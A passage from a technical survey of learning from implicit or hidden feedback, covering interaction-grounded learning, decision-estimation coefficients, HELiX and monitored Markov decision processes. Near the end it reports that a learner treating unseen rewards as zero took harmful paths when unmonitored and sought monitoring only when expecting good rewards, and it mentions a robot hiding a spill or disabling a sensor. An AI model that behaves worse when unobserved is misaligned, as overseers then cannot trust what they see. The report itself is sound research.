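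The signals therefore look the same in all ten environments, so any method that uses only the signals must produce the same decoder for each. Some digit gets the lowest decoded reward. In the environment where that digit signals a right guess, a policy that maximises the decoded reward avoids every right answer, so its true reward is 0. Interaction-grounded learning can succeed because it also uses the contexts and actions. In environment 7, a policy that always guesses correctly makes every signal a 7. This policy scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 when paired with a decoder that treats 7 as approval. The reversed solution, which pairs a policy that is always wrong with a decoder that treats every digit except 7 as approval, scores only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

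### Signals that contain the action

Later work allows signals to depend on more than the reward. Each version still excludes some ordinary human reactions.

| The signal may depend on | A human signal that fits | A human signal that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| the reward | the same grunt of annoyance after every mistake | a brain recording that also reflects what the device displayed |
| the reward and the action | that brain recording | a shrug that means "fine" from one user and "no" from another |
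| the reward and the context, including who the user is | that shrug | "I asked for Thai food, not French" |

The complaint doesn't fit any of the three rows, because it mentions both the request and the mistake.

Xie and colleagues address the case in the second row in a 2022 paper. They imagine a device that guesses which number a person is thinking of and displays its guess. The person's brain signal then reflects both the number they see and whether they judge it to be right or wrong.

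The original method can fail badly on such signals, as an example adapted from theirs shows. The learner guesses a number from 1 to 10, and each number is equally likely to be correct. The signal is the guessed number if the guess is wrong and the next number if it is right, with 1 following 10. A policy that always guesses correctly produces all ten signals equally often, and so does random guessing, so the correct policy scores 0 with every decoder. But a policy that always guesses 1 produces the signal 1 in 90% of rounds. With a decoder that treats the signal 1 as approval, this policy scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although it is right no more often than chance.

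The remedy is to learn a separate decoder for each action. Consider only the rounds in which the device displayed 7. The action is now the same throughout, so the brain activity before the guess and the signal after it can be related only through whether 7 was right. The learner looks for a function f of the context and a decoder ψ of the signal whose outputs vary together as strongly as possible. If 7 is right in a share ρ of these rounds, their covariance is

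ρ(1 − ρ) × (f₁ − f₀) × (ψ₁ − ψ₀),

where f₁ and f₀ are the average outputs of f when 7 is right and wrong. The covariance is largest when both functions separate right from wrong as well as they can. If 7 is always right or always wrong, it is zero and the learner finds nothing.

Reversing both functions leaves the covariance unchanged, so the sign problem returns for each action separately. Ten actions give 1,024 combinations of signs. For every action, the designer must therefore know a baseline under which that action is right either clearly less or clearly more than half the time. This requires more than knowing that random actions are mostly wrong overall. Random guessing is such a baseline if nobody thinks of any one number in half the rounds or more.

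Xie and colleagues tested the new method on a simulated version of the number task with three numbers, using software that generates artificial brain scans from real ones. The new method was right 89% of the time with 1% noise in the signal and 64% of the time with 10% noise, while the original method stayed at about 33%, which is chance. They also turned 271 standard classification datasets into tasks of this kind, where the signal was two unlabelled numbers, the action and the reward. The new method averaged 36% accuracy, compared with 58% for a learner that saw the reward and 16% for the original method. On the 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples, the new method averaged 50%, which suggests that much of the gap comes from a lack of data.

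### Noisy signals

The original method also needs a decoder that clearly separates the signals after right and wrong actions. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, relax this requirement. They use *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero only if the two are independent. If signals depend only on the reward, then once the reward is known, the signal reveals nothing more about the context and action. They therefore look for a decoder that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

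I(signal; context and action | decoded reward) − β × I(context and action; decoded reward).

The first term penalises a decoder that leaves some connection between the signal and the context or action unexplained. The second favours a decoder that tends to give the same verdict for the same context and action, which keeps it from following random variation in the signal. The number β sets the balance between them.

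Hu and colleagues repeated the digit experiment but replaced some of the signals with misleading images, such as letters or digits that depended on the context or action. With 10% of signals replaced, their method was right 65% to 74% of the time, depending on the kind of noise. It was more accurate than the original method for every kind of noise tested and at replacement rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Without noise, the two methods were about equally accurate.

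The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 10 to 16 percentage points at 10% noise. Hu and colleagues suspect that training several neural networks jointly caused this variation. Without noise, giving the decoder the context and action as well as the signal lowered its accuracy from 82% to 63%. A decoder with these extra inputs can produce verdicts without using the signal.

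The quantity above has the same value for a decoder and its reverse, so this method cannot determine the sign either. Hu and colleagues choose whichever of the two implies that random actions are right less than half the time.

### Users who signal differently

Different people can express the same reaction in different ways. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones. In another study, online news readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. A decoder that treats every click as approval would misread many of these users.

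They therefore let the signal depend on the user as well as the reward, but not directly on the action. A user may express satisfaction in any way that is the same for all content. The learner can no longer compare signals across users, so it tries to use the context and the signal to work out which action it took. This is called *inverse kinematics*, after a method in robotics for working out a movement from its result. If the signal helps to predict the action, it must do so through the reward.

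A learner can work out which signal means approval if approval narrows down the correct action more than disapproval does. Suppose an assistant chooses at random among five answer formats, only one of which suits a given request. Approval identifies the suitable format, while disapproval leaves four possibilities. With only two formats, either signal would identify the suitable one, so the learner could not tell the signals apart this way.

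Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a regret guarantee. Let f(a) be the probability that action a satisfies the user in a given context, and let F be the sum of these probabilities over all K actions. If the learner acts at random, the probability that it took action a is

- f(a) / F after a signal that follows a reward of 1, and
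- (1 − f(a)) / (K − F) after a signal that follows a reward of 0.

Suppose the best of the five formats satisfies the user 90% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, so that F = 1.3.

| Action | Probability before the signal | After a signal of satisfaction | After a signal of dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best format | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Each other format | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

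The learner counts a reward of 1 only if the signal gives the action it took a probability of at least 0.69. If it uses the best format, it always decodes the reward correctly. If another format happens to satisfy the user, the probability is only 0.08, so the learner misses the reward and estimates the format's value as 0 instead of 0.1. Such errors only lower the estimates of inferior actions, so the best action still has the highest estimate.

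In practice, the learner has to estimate these probabilities. With a sharp cutoff, a small error such as estimating 0.65 instead of 0.69 would turn a reward of 1 into 0. Zhang and colleagues replace the cutoff with a ramp, which in this example rises from 0 at a probability of 0.48 to 1 at 0.69, so an estimate of 0.65 gives a reward of about 0.8. With this change, they prove a regret bound of order T^(2/3) for finite sets of candidate models.

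The designer must know two bounds that hold in every context. F must be below a known number α, which is less than K/2, and the best action must satisfy the user with probability at least θ, a known number greater than α/(K − α). The first bound means that random actions must be mostly wrong for every user and every request, not just on average. The proof also requires that the signal determine the reward exactly for someone who understands the user. This fails if a user sometimes thanks the assistant for a bad answer out of politeness.

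Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on digits with signals that depended on the image. After a right guess, the learner saw the next higher digit, and after a wrong one, the next lower digit. An image of a 5 could mean that the learner had correctly recognised a 4 or misread a 6. The best version reached 90% accuracy on new images. Accuracy was about three percentage points higher with the ramp in one version of the algorithm and about one point higher in the other, but with only four runs each, these differences are within the variation between runs.

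### When a complaint looks like praise

A reward of 1 or 0 cannot distinguish a bored user from an angry one. Maghakian and colleagues encountered this problem in data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. Their method treats a signal as a sign of reward if observing it more than doubles the probability of the action taken. If more than half of random recommendations leave users indifferent, a signal of indifference can at most double that probability, so a larger increase must reflect a stronger reaction. But that reaction may be dislike, which can be as rare and as specific to certain images as enthusiasm.

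The first version by Maghakian and colleagues had only two reward levels and counted every strong reaction as approval. It produced about 34% more dislikes than the service's own hand-designed reward. They then added a third level for dissatisfaction, which required telling the learner that certain signals, such as clicks on a dislike button, are never positive. The new version did about as well as the hand-designed reward on clicks, likes and dislikes. They could compare only these signals because users' actual satisfaction was hidden. The improvement also came from telling the learner part of what the feedback means, which it was supposed to infer on its own.

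A similar error can occur with the complaint "I asked for Thai food, not French". The complaint shows exactly which action the learner took, so a flexible model that predicts actions from signals would give that action a probability near 1. A learner with two reward levels would then count the complaint as strong approval. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that people's reactions can depend on the content as well as their satisfaction. They call the problem intractable if this dependence is arbitrary, but hope that a restricted form is manageable.

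### Conversations with several steps

An assistant may ask a question and look something up before giving the answer that the user judges. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to interactions with several steps. The learner starts with a context, such as a user's request, and passes through a fixed number of states, choosing an action in each. At the end it receives a single signal, which may depend on the context, the final state and the reward, but not on the final action or the path that led to that state.

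Their algorithm

1. learns how to reach each final state, and ignores those that it can rarely reach,
2. takes random actions in the remaining final states and learns to predict the action from the context and signal,
3. turns these predictions into estimated rewards with a ramp like the one above, and
4. uses the estimated rewards to learn a policy for the whole conversation.

Some final states are *homogeneous*, meaning that every action has the same probability c of satisfying the user. The signal then carries no information about the action, so inverse kinematics cannot decode it. This matters here because the learner must decide whether to enter the state at all. It wouldn't matter in the single-step setting, where all actions would be equally good.

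Suppose that if an assistant asks a clarifying question, its best answer then satisfies the user 60% of the time. If it skips the question, it reaches a state where all answers are equally good, and users say "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30%, whatever it answers. If "A" means approval in that state, the approval rate there, c, is 0.7, and the assistant should skip the question. If "B" means approval, c is 0.3 and it should ask. The assistant can't work out which is true from what "A" means after a clarifying question, because the model allows users to signal differently in different states. The designer must therefore supply c in advance.

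Zhang and colleagues reply that homogeneous states are usually failures, such as a conversation that ends in "I don't know", so the designer can set c to 0. But a conversation can go so well that any reasonable last message would please the user. Their model uses one value of c for all homogeneous states, so it cannot account for both kinds. A learner with c = 0 would avoid the successful conversations as if they were failures.

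The regret over T conversations is of order T^(3/4), compared with T^(2/3) in the single-step setting. For a million conversations, ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 instead of 10,000. The regret is higher because final states take effort to reach. Suppose the learner collects n random actions in each final state but ignores states it can reach in less than a fraction ε of conversations. Collecting the data takes about n/ε conversations, ignoring the rare states adds at most εT to the regret, and decoder errors add about T/√n. These three amounts are equal when n = √T and ε = T^(−1/4), which makes each of them T^(3/4). In the single-step setting, the learner can collect n random actions in n rounds, and balancing n against T/√n gives T^(2/3). Nobody knows whether T^(3/4) is the best possible rate.

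Zhang and colleagues make two further assumptions that are doubtful for conversations with people. The first is that the way one state leads to the next does not depend on the context, but different users will answer the same clarifying question differently. They defend this assumption for problems in which the context only sets the task and the environment always follows the same laws, and they leave the more general case to future work. The second is that satisfaction depends mainly on the final response, which excludes a user who gets the right booking but resents having to answer three questions first.

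A test of the approach used about 3,700 requests to book a restaurant or cinema tickets. The assistant chose one of three clarifying questions and then one of five bookings, only one of which was correct. It acted at random on the first 500 requests to train the decoder, then learned a policy on the rest. By the end, its average true reward was about 0.95 out of 1. The test used a simpler algorithm than the theorem does, because the state was the entire dialogue so far and the assistant could not learn how to reach every possible dialogue.

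In this experiment, a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote the feedback instead of real users. Its prompt stated whether the user was satisfied, and it responded with one or two sentences of praise or complaint. The published prompts include no details of the booking, so the feedback could hardly depend on the particular mistake, and the central assumption held almost by design. The decoder was a fine-tuned copy of the same model, which could already recognize praise and complaints. The result shows that a policy can learn from decoded text without seeing rewards, but it is weak evidence that a learner can discover the meaning of unfamiliar human signals.

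## How is learnability measured when goals and feedback are open-ended?

The observability tests use tables that stay small when the only possible goals are brief answers and thorough ones. But a user's goal for a writing assistant might combine 20 yes-or-no preferences about things like tone, length and sources, which makes 1,048,576 possible goals, and the user might type any comment in reply. Nobody could write out tables that large. Even with the tables, a designer would learn only whether the right choice is learnable, not how many comments it would take to learn it.

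Theories of open-ended feedback start from a list of *models* instead. Each model describes one way the user might be, specifying the loss from every action and the probability of every response. The list can be implicit, such as all possible settings of a neural network, but it must include the true model. These theories replace the yes-or-no test with a number that measures how much regret a learner must incur to tell the models apart.

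### Regret minus information

Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, call this number the *decision-estimation coefficient*. It is the quantity that Balagopalan and colleagues replaced with explicit formulas because it is so hard to compute. Let ĝ be the learner's current best guess at the right model. The coefficient is

dec_γ(ĝ) = min over p, max over g, of Σₐ p(a) [Δ_g(a) − γ D²_g(a)].

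The learner chooses p, the probability of taking each action. An opponent who knows p then picks the true model g from the list. Δ_g(a) is, as before, the gap between action a and the best action under g. D²_g(a) is the information from action a, measured by how differently g and ĝ predict the response to it. It equals 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the overlap between the two predicted distributions of responses, so it is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if they have no response in common. γ is the amount of regret the learner will accept for a unit of information.

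The single user always wants the same kind of answer but gives the wrong reply to 20% of questions, and each question incurs a loss of 0.7. Suppose the assistant guesses that this user wants thorough answers. If the guess is wrong, the overlap between predicted and actual replies is 0.8, so each question yields 0.4 units of information. At γ = 10, the best plan is to ask with probability 0.2 and otherwise answer thoroughly. If the guess is right, the regret is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. If it is wrong, the regret is 0.94, but subtracting γ times the expected information, 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, again leaves 0.14. As γ grows, the assistant asks less often and the coefficient, 0.7/(1 + 0.4γ), shrinks towards zero.

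A bound on total regret follows almost at once. The true model is one of those the opponent could have picked, so the regret in any round is at most the coefficient plus γ times the squared distance between the truth and the guess. Adding up the rounds gives a bound of the same form as the one for the regression method of Balagopalan and colleagues:

regret ≤ T × dec_γ + γ × (total estimation error),

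where dec_γ is now the largest coefficient for any guess, including blends of several models. The algorithm that achieves this, *Estimation-to-Decisions*, re-estimates the model in every round, solves the min-max problem for that estimate and draws an action. With N models on the list, a standard estimator keeps the total error to about ln N.

Regret grows at the familiar rates of √T if the coefficient falls like 1/γ and T^(2/3) if it falls like 1/√γ. The T^(2/3) rate applies to an assistant that serves users with varying wishes and incurs a loss of 0.7 each time it asks, because the coefficient for a guess that users are evenly split is about √(0.2/γ). If two models predict the same responses to every action but share no best action, the coefficient stays above a fixed level however large γ is, and regret grows in proportion to T.

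Unlike the four classes, the coefficient also reflects how much each response reveals. Foster and colleagues show that it is about k/γ for a bandit with k actions and about 1/γ if the learner sees every action's reward. With 1,000 actions, a bandit's regret is therefore about 32 times as large as it would be if the learner saw every reward. Adding observations unrelated to the model doesn't change the coefficient, and discarding part of an observation never lowers it.

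The distance compares whole distributions of responses because averages can miss the most useful information. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give an example in which the best of k actions has an average reward of 3/4 and the others have 1/2. The other actions' rewards have normally distributed noise, while the best action's reward is always exactly 0 or 1. A learner can therefore find the best action by trying each one once, whereas a learner that looked only at averages would need many tries. Similarly, the wording of a comment may reveal far more than its degree of approval.

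### When only the final choice counts

The 2021 theory assumes that the learner sees its reward along with any other observation. Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*. The learner still knows how good each action would be if a given model were true, but it sees only the other observations, not its reward. After T rounds of exploring, it chooses one final action and is judged only by how far that action falls short of the best one. They describe this as a version of partial monitoring in which outcomes are random, the learner is judged on its final choice instead of total regret, and the sets of actions and responses can be very large.

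Since exploring is now free, the learner can use one distribution, q, to explore and another, p, for its final choice:

dec_ε(ĝ) = min over p and q, max over g, of Σₐ p(a) Δ_g(a), where g must satisfy Σₐ q(a) D²_g(a) ≤ ε².

The opponent may pick only models that exploration would not have distinguished from the guess. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) introduced this form of the coefficient for problems with visible rewards, where it determines the achievable accuracy up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on ln N. The same algorithm works unchanged when the rewards are hidden. After T rounds, the final action's gap is at most the coefficient at an ε of order √(ln N / T).

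Under this standard, a question that loses 0.7 and one that loses 100 are equally useful to the assistant, so easy and hard games no longer differ. The difference returns when the exploration involves real users, because the loss from every question then counts again.

Hidden rewards also make the theory less exact. Foster and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds, one of which can be the square of the other, and show that no measure in a broad class can close this gap. They construct two problems with the same reward functions and the same distance between every pair of models. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a learner can find an action within 0.01 of the best after about 100 rounds in one problem but needs about 10,000 in the other. A designer therefore cannot determine how much data a long list of goals requires by comparing the goals two at a time, as the observability tests do.

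The same paper connects hidden rewards to games between several players. Players in these games may see their own payoffs but not how much they would gain by switching strategies, which determines whether they have reached an equilibrium. Foster and colleagues show how to turn any hidden-reward problem into a two-player game that is almost exactly as difficult.

### A thousand candidate goals

A short conversation can be enough even when there are many possible goals. Suppose there are N candidate goals, each calling for a different answer, and the assistant has a large stock of yes-or-no questions. Every goal implies a reply to every question, and any two goals imply different replies to half of the questions. The user gives the reply implied by their actual goal 80% of the time. Asking one random question then provides noisy evidence about all N goals.

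Compare the true goal with a wrong one. On half the questions they predict the same replies, with an overlap of 1, and on the other half the overlap is 0.8, so the average is 0.9. By the argument used earlier for a single user, the chance that the replies to m questions make any of the N − 1 wrong goals look at least as probable as the true one is at most (N − 1) × 0.9^m. This falls below 1% when

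m ≥ ln(100(N − 1)) / ln(1/0.9) ≈ 9.5 × ln(100N).

A yes-or-no reply that is right 80% of the time carries at most 0.278 bits, and identifying one of N equally likely goals takes log₂ N bits. The assistant therefore needs at least about log₂ N / 0.278 questions to identify the goal reliably.

| Candidate goals | Questions that are enough for 99% reliability | Rough minimum from counting bits | Answers to try if the user only ever confirms or rejects an answer |
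|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110 | 36 | up to 999 |
| 1,000,000 | 175 | 72 | up to 999,999 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 241 | 108 | up to 999,999,999 |

The values in the last column grow in proportion to N, even though they assume a user who never makes a mistake, because each rejection eliminates only one goal. The number of questions grows with log N because each reply gives evidence about every goal at once.

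The hidden-reward theorem gives the same logarithmic growth. Any two goals are 0.2 apart in average squared distance, so when ε is less than half the square root of 0.2, at most one goal can lie within ε of any guess. The learner chooses the best answer for that goal, and the coefficient is zero. With the theorem's constants, however, this takes about 350,000 questions for 1,000 goals and 99% reliability, compared with 110 in the direct calculation. The general theory therefore helps predict how the number of questions grows with the number of goals, but it is nearly useless for planning how many questions to ask.

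### Comments that explain a mistake

To use the coefficient, a learner needs the probability of every response under every model, which is unrealistic for free text. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that needs less. In each round, it takes an action and reads a comment, but it never sees the reward. It considers *hypotheses*, texts that each describe the whole problem, for example by stating which kinds of films a user enjoys. Instead of probabilities, it has a *verifier*, which takes an action, a comment and a hypothesis and returns a penalty from 0 to 1, where 0 means the comment fits the hypothesis.

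Suppose an assistant gives a long answer and the user writes "I only needed the date." A good verifier penalises the hypothesis that this user wants full background, but not the hypotheses that the user wants brief answers or wants only dates. When a hypothesis survives the verifier, we know only that nothing so far contradicts it.

The verifier may misread individual comments, but the feedback must be *unbiased*, meaning that when a hypothesis is true, no other hypothesis has a lower average penalty over the comments it would produce. Politeness can break this condition. For example, a user might dislike long answers but praise 60% of them to be polite. If the verifier takes praise literally, the true hypothesis has an average penalty of 0.6, while the hypothesis that the user likes long answers has an average penalty of 0.4. More comments would make the learner more confident in the wrong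 hypothesis.

Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by the *transfer eluder dimension*, which they adapted from a measure by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy for learners that see rewards. Roughly, it is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each new action could still surprise the learner. An action extends the sequence if there are two hypotheses such that

- the first fits the feedback that the second would produce on all the earlier actions, with a total excess penalty of at most ε², and
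- the two disagree by more than ε about the reward of the new action.

In the main example, the learner looks for a hidden solution with L steps and has k options for each step. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise.

| What the feedback reveals | Dimension grows like | With k = 10 and L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| whether the whole solution is right | k^L | 100,000 |
| the position of the first wrong step | kL | 50 |
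| the first wrong step and its correction | L | 5 |
| the whole correct solution | a constant | 1 |

If the learner knows only whether the whole sequence is correct, each failure eliminates one of 100,000 sequences. If it knows where the first mistake is, it can keep the steps before it and try the ten options at that position, so the numbers of options at each position are added instead of multiplied. If it is given the correct step, it doesn't have to search at that position. For ten steps instead of five, the numbers would be ten billion, 100, 10 and 1.

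The gain depends on what the comments are about. Xu and colleagues prove that, by this measure, learning from feedback is never harder than learning from reward if the feedback is *discriminative*. This means that whenever two hypotheses imply different rewards, the verifier can tell them apart to a similar degree. Feedback from a user who comments only on the font fails this condition.

Feedback can also fail the condition and still be ideal. Suppose the user names the best answer in every comment, but their satisfaction with the other answers could be anything. The dimension is then infinite because the comments never reveal those other rewards, yet the learner can choose the best answer after a single comment. The dimension measures how hard it is to recover the rewards, which the learner doesn't need for this decision. Xu and colleagues therefore say that the dimension is not a lower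 bound on regret, and they leave finding a better measure as an open problem.

### HELiX

Their algorithm, *HELiX*, repeats three steps:

1. It keeps the hypotheses whose average penalty so far is close to the smallest.
2. If some action is best under all of these, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise, it finds the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the best action under that hypothesis.

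The second step handles the user who names the best answer, because the learner stops exploring once the remaining hypotheses agree on what to do. With N hypotheses and dimension d, the regret over T rounds grows as T^(3/4) (ln N)^(1/4) √d, up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on T improves to √T for verifiers that compute a squared error of a particular form.

The bound is very loose when feedback is clear. For the five-step solution with corrections, where N = 100,000 and d = 5, the explicit version of the bound gives a regret of about 790,000 over a million rounds, but a learner that adopts each correction is wrong at most five times. The bound is loose here because it also has to cover noisy verifiers of every kind.

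A more serious limitation is that the third step relies on optimism, which can fail, as it does in bandit methods, when the informative action is never the best one. With a single user who never comments on answers, HELiX may answer briefly every time and never ask. The transfer eluder dimension is infinite in this case, because the learner can still be wrong about a brief answer however many it has given, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The hidden-reward theory covers this case because its separate exploring distribution can put all its weight on asking.

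Xu and colleagues built a version by prompting a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, and tested it on two games with a limit of 20 turns. On each turn, the model writes three hypotheses that fit the history, each with its best action, and then scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action has the top score under all three, the program takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest score under any hypothesis. In Battleship, the player fires at a grid to sink three hidden ships and reads whether each shot hit. In Minesweeper, the player uncovers squares and reads how many neighbouring squares hold mines. The player did not see the game's numerical score, such as 0.5 for a hit that doesn't sink the ship.

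HELiX earned more total reward in both games than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons once and acts. The margin was large in Minesweeper. HELiX also beat a variant without the second step, checking for agreement, which suggests that this check matters as well as generating several ideas. But HELiX used about four times as many tokens as the chain-of-thought baseline, which was not given the same budget.

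These games are weak evidence about inferring goals. The player knows from the start that it should sink ships or avoid mines, and only has to discover the layout of the board. The games also don't fit the theory's assumption that an action has the same reward every time, because firing at the same square twice is pointless.

Xu and colleagues checked one consequence of the unbiased-feedback assumption. They reviewed ten Battleship games by hand and found that the candidate set contained the true hypothesis on about 96% of turns. The theoretical algorithm cannot recover a true hypothesis once it drops out, but the practical version can, because it generates new hypotheses every turn. These hypotheses are not always sensible. One published transcript includes a guess about the location of a two-square ship, although the ships in the paper's description of the game occupy five, four and three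 squares.

### What the learner already knows

The short conversations in these theories depend on extensive prior knowledge. The hidden-reward learner knows the probability of every response under every goal, and HELiX has a verifier that can judge whether a comment fits a hypothesis. Both learners also know the reward each candidate goal implies for each action. In interaction-grounded learning, by contrast, the learner must work out what the signals mean.

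A learner still needs to know what the feedback means, even if it lists the possible meanings as further hypotheses. If a user reacts only with the private code "A" or "B", the hypothesis that "A" means approval and the hypothesis that it means annoyance both fit every comment, so no verifier can choose between them. In practice, a language model learns what feedback means from training on human text. That training is a reasonable guide to a plain complaint but a less reliable one to sarcasm or politeness, and Battleship's reports of hits and misses are too simple to test it.

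Errors in this knowledge also do not average out over time. If the learner is wrong by up to 0.05 about the reward each hypothesis implies, Xu and colleagues' bound grows by 0.1 per round, or 100,000 over a million rounds. A verifier with an average error of Δ adds a term of order √Δ per round, so an average error of 0.01 can add about as much.

The hardest requirement to check is that the learner's hypotheses include the true one. Suppose all of an assistant's hypotheses concern the length of its answers, but the user is unhappy because the answers cite no sources. The assistant treats "This doesn't help" as evidence against whatever length it has just tried, and keeps whichever hypothesis fits best. HELiX may then stop exploring because every remaining hypothesis recommends the same action, even though the user is still unhappy.

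## What changes when feedback must be sought and actions have lasting effects?

In most of the problems so far, an action in one round doesn't change the situation in the next. An assistant that wants to know more asks a question, incurs a loss of c, and moves on to the next request. A household robot, by contrast, may have to finish tidying a room, find the owner and wait for her verdict to learn whether it did the job well. The check takes time, and it may reduce the robot's reward or disturb the thing the robot wanted to check. Some actions, such as throwing away a letter, can't be undone.

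*Reinforcement learning* is the study of learners in such environments. At each step the environment is in some *state*, and the learner's action affects the next state and the reward it earns. Later rewards usually count for less: a reward n steps ahead is weighted by γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. Roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps then matter to the learner, and this number takes the place of T.

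Most of the theory assumes the learner sees its reward at every step. The multi-step version of interaction-grounded learning drops this assumption, but its learner receives a signal at the end of every conversation without having to seek it.

### Two states that look alike

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) starts from an example with three states. The learner begins in a neutral state with a reward of 1/2. From any state, one of its two actions leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0. The learner knows these rewards but not which action leads to which state, and all three states look the same. It could reverse any mistake in a single step, but it never finds out that it has made one, so it is no better off than the assistant that cannot ask.

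Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given everything the learner has observed, produces a reward the learner can compute and leaves every policy's expected total unchanged, but it changes the regret. Suppose that the two possibilities are equally likely and γ = 0.99. The computed reward is then 1/2 at every step, so every policy has a total of 50 and the regret appears to be zero. Someone who knew which action was which would earn 1/2 once and 1 at every step after that, for a total of 99.5, so the learner's real regret is 49.5 on average.

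This regret doesn't show up after the substitution because the substitution also lowers the benchmark. The informed competitor now knows how the environment works, but its reward is still computed as if it didn't. A learner can therefore make the best possible use of its beliefs and still have no chance of learning what it needs to know.

### Rewards defined by what one could observe

The good and bad states in this example differ only in name, since no observation could tell them apart. Kosoy therefore lets the reward depend only on the *instrumental state*, which consists of the probabilities of all future observations under every possible course of action. Two states with the same probabilities count as one, so they must have the same reward. The reward can still concern things that the learner never checks. For example, a donor who pays for malaria prevention abroad may never see the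 result, but someone could go there and look.

She also requires the reward to be continuous, so observations in the very distant future can matter only a little, and to respect mixtures. For example, if a coin toss decides which of two states the learner is in, the reward before the toss must be the average of the two states' rewards, because no experiment can distinguish the toss from a single state with the averaged probabilities.

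These conditions are enough to make the reward testable. Suppose a sealed box has two levers, and pulling either one breaks the box. Each lever has some probability of ringing a bell when pulled, and the reward is the average of the two probabilities. The learner can't try both levers on the same box, but it can choose one by tossing a fair coin, pull it, and write down 1 if the bell rings and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of this number equals the reward of the box before the test.

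Kosoy proves that such an experiment exists for every reward between 0 and 1 that meets her conditions. The experiment is certain to end, and it produces a score between −2 and 2 whose expected value is the reward. Conversely, every experiment that is certain to end and gives a bounded score defines a reward that meets the conditions. Her proof generalizes the coin toss. It breaks the reward into parts that each depend on a single course of action of limited length, and the experiment picks one part at random and tests only that part.

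The estimate applies to the state at the start of the experiment, which may no longer exist by the end. Kosoy imagines a machine that uses levers to bend scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but doing so makes the levers' manipulators jerk and ruins the paperclips. The machine therefore has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and earn nearly all its reward without seeing the results.

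### Gold and silver balls

A learner that can test a reward must also decide how often to test it. Kosoy's example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see every ball's colour and position but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it observes the full state without observing the reward. The robot can find out a ball's weight by experimenting with it, but it isn't sorting while it experiments.

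Her algorithm applies Thompson sampling to whole environments. The learner draws an environment, follows the best policy for it for a while, then runs the reward experiment and draws again. This schedule forces the learner to run the experiment even when doing so is never the best action. The time between experiments is random, so the learner can't keep visiting a state without sometimes testing it.

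As γ approaches 1, the average regret per step is at most a constant times

[(τ + t)(d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))]^(1/3).

Here t is the longest expected duration of an experiment, and τ measures how much the learner's total reward can depend on where it starts. d₁ and d₂ measure how varied the possible reward functions are, and d₂ is closely related to the eluder dimension from the previous section. With T = 1/(1 − γ), the regret per step shrinks like T^(−1/3), apart from the logarithm. Over T steps this adds up to T^(2/3), the same rate as for hard games, because here too each test gives up a fixed amount of reward. For a horizon of a million steps, leaving out constants, the algorithm runs about 10,000 experiments, or about one every hundred steps. If τ is small, multiplying t by eight only doubles the bound.

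If the only two hypotheses were that gold is heavier and that silver is heavier, the regret would be far smaller, as it was for a single user with a fixed goal. The bound also leaves out a second term, which shrinks faster but depends on how much the environment's possible laws of motion vary. Kosoy warns that this term may be large in realistic problems.

### Rewards behind a monitor

In a simpler form of reward test, the learner either sees its reward at a given step or doesn't. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this case by splitting the learner's world into an environment, which produces a reward at every step, and a *monitor*, which determines whether the learner sees it. The monitor has its own states (such as whether the owner is at home), actions (such as calling her) and rewards (usually penalties for being watched). The learner's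 objective is the sum of all the rewards, seen and unseen.

The split matters because the monitor does not affect the environment's reward. If a robot spills water while its owner is out, it hears no complaint, but the spill is as bad as it would be if she were there. A robot that has learned this gains nothing by hiding a spill or disabling a sensor. It can also plan, for instance by trying unfamiliar actions while she is there to react.

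Simple ways of handling unseen rewards can fail even on a small task. Parisi and colleagues tested several on a grid of nine cells, with a reward of 1 at the goal, −10 in certain cells and −0.2 for each monitored step. A learner that counted unseen rewards as 0 walked through the −10 cells unmonitored and asked for monitoring only where it expected a good reward. A second learner, which skipped its update whenever the reward was hidden, learned to ask for monitoring at every step. When it had to press a button to turn monitoring on, this second learner moved at random while monitoring was off, because it had learned nothing in that condition. These failures occurred in all 100 runs.

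A reward model solves this problem. The learner stores the average reward it has seen for each action in each environment state and uses this average whether or not it is being watched. It can then learn an optimal policy if three conditions hold: it can reach every state from every other, every reward is visible under some state and action of the monitor, and the monitor never shows a false reward. The second condition is a sequential analogue of global observability. The third makes the setting easier than partial monitoring in one respect, because the learner never has to infer a reward from another symbol.

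### Exploring without optimism

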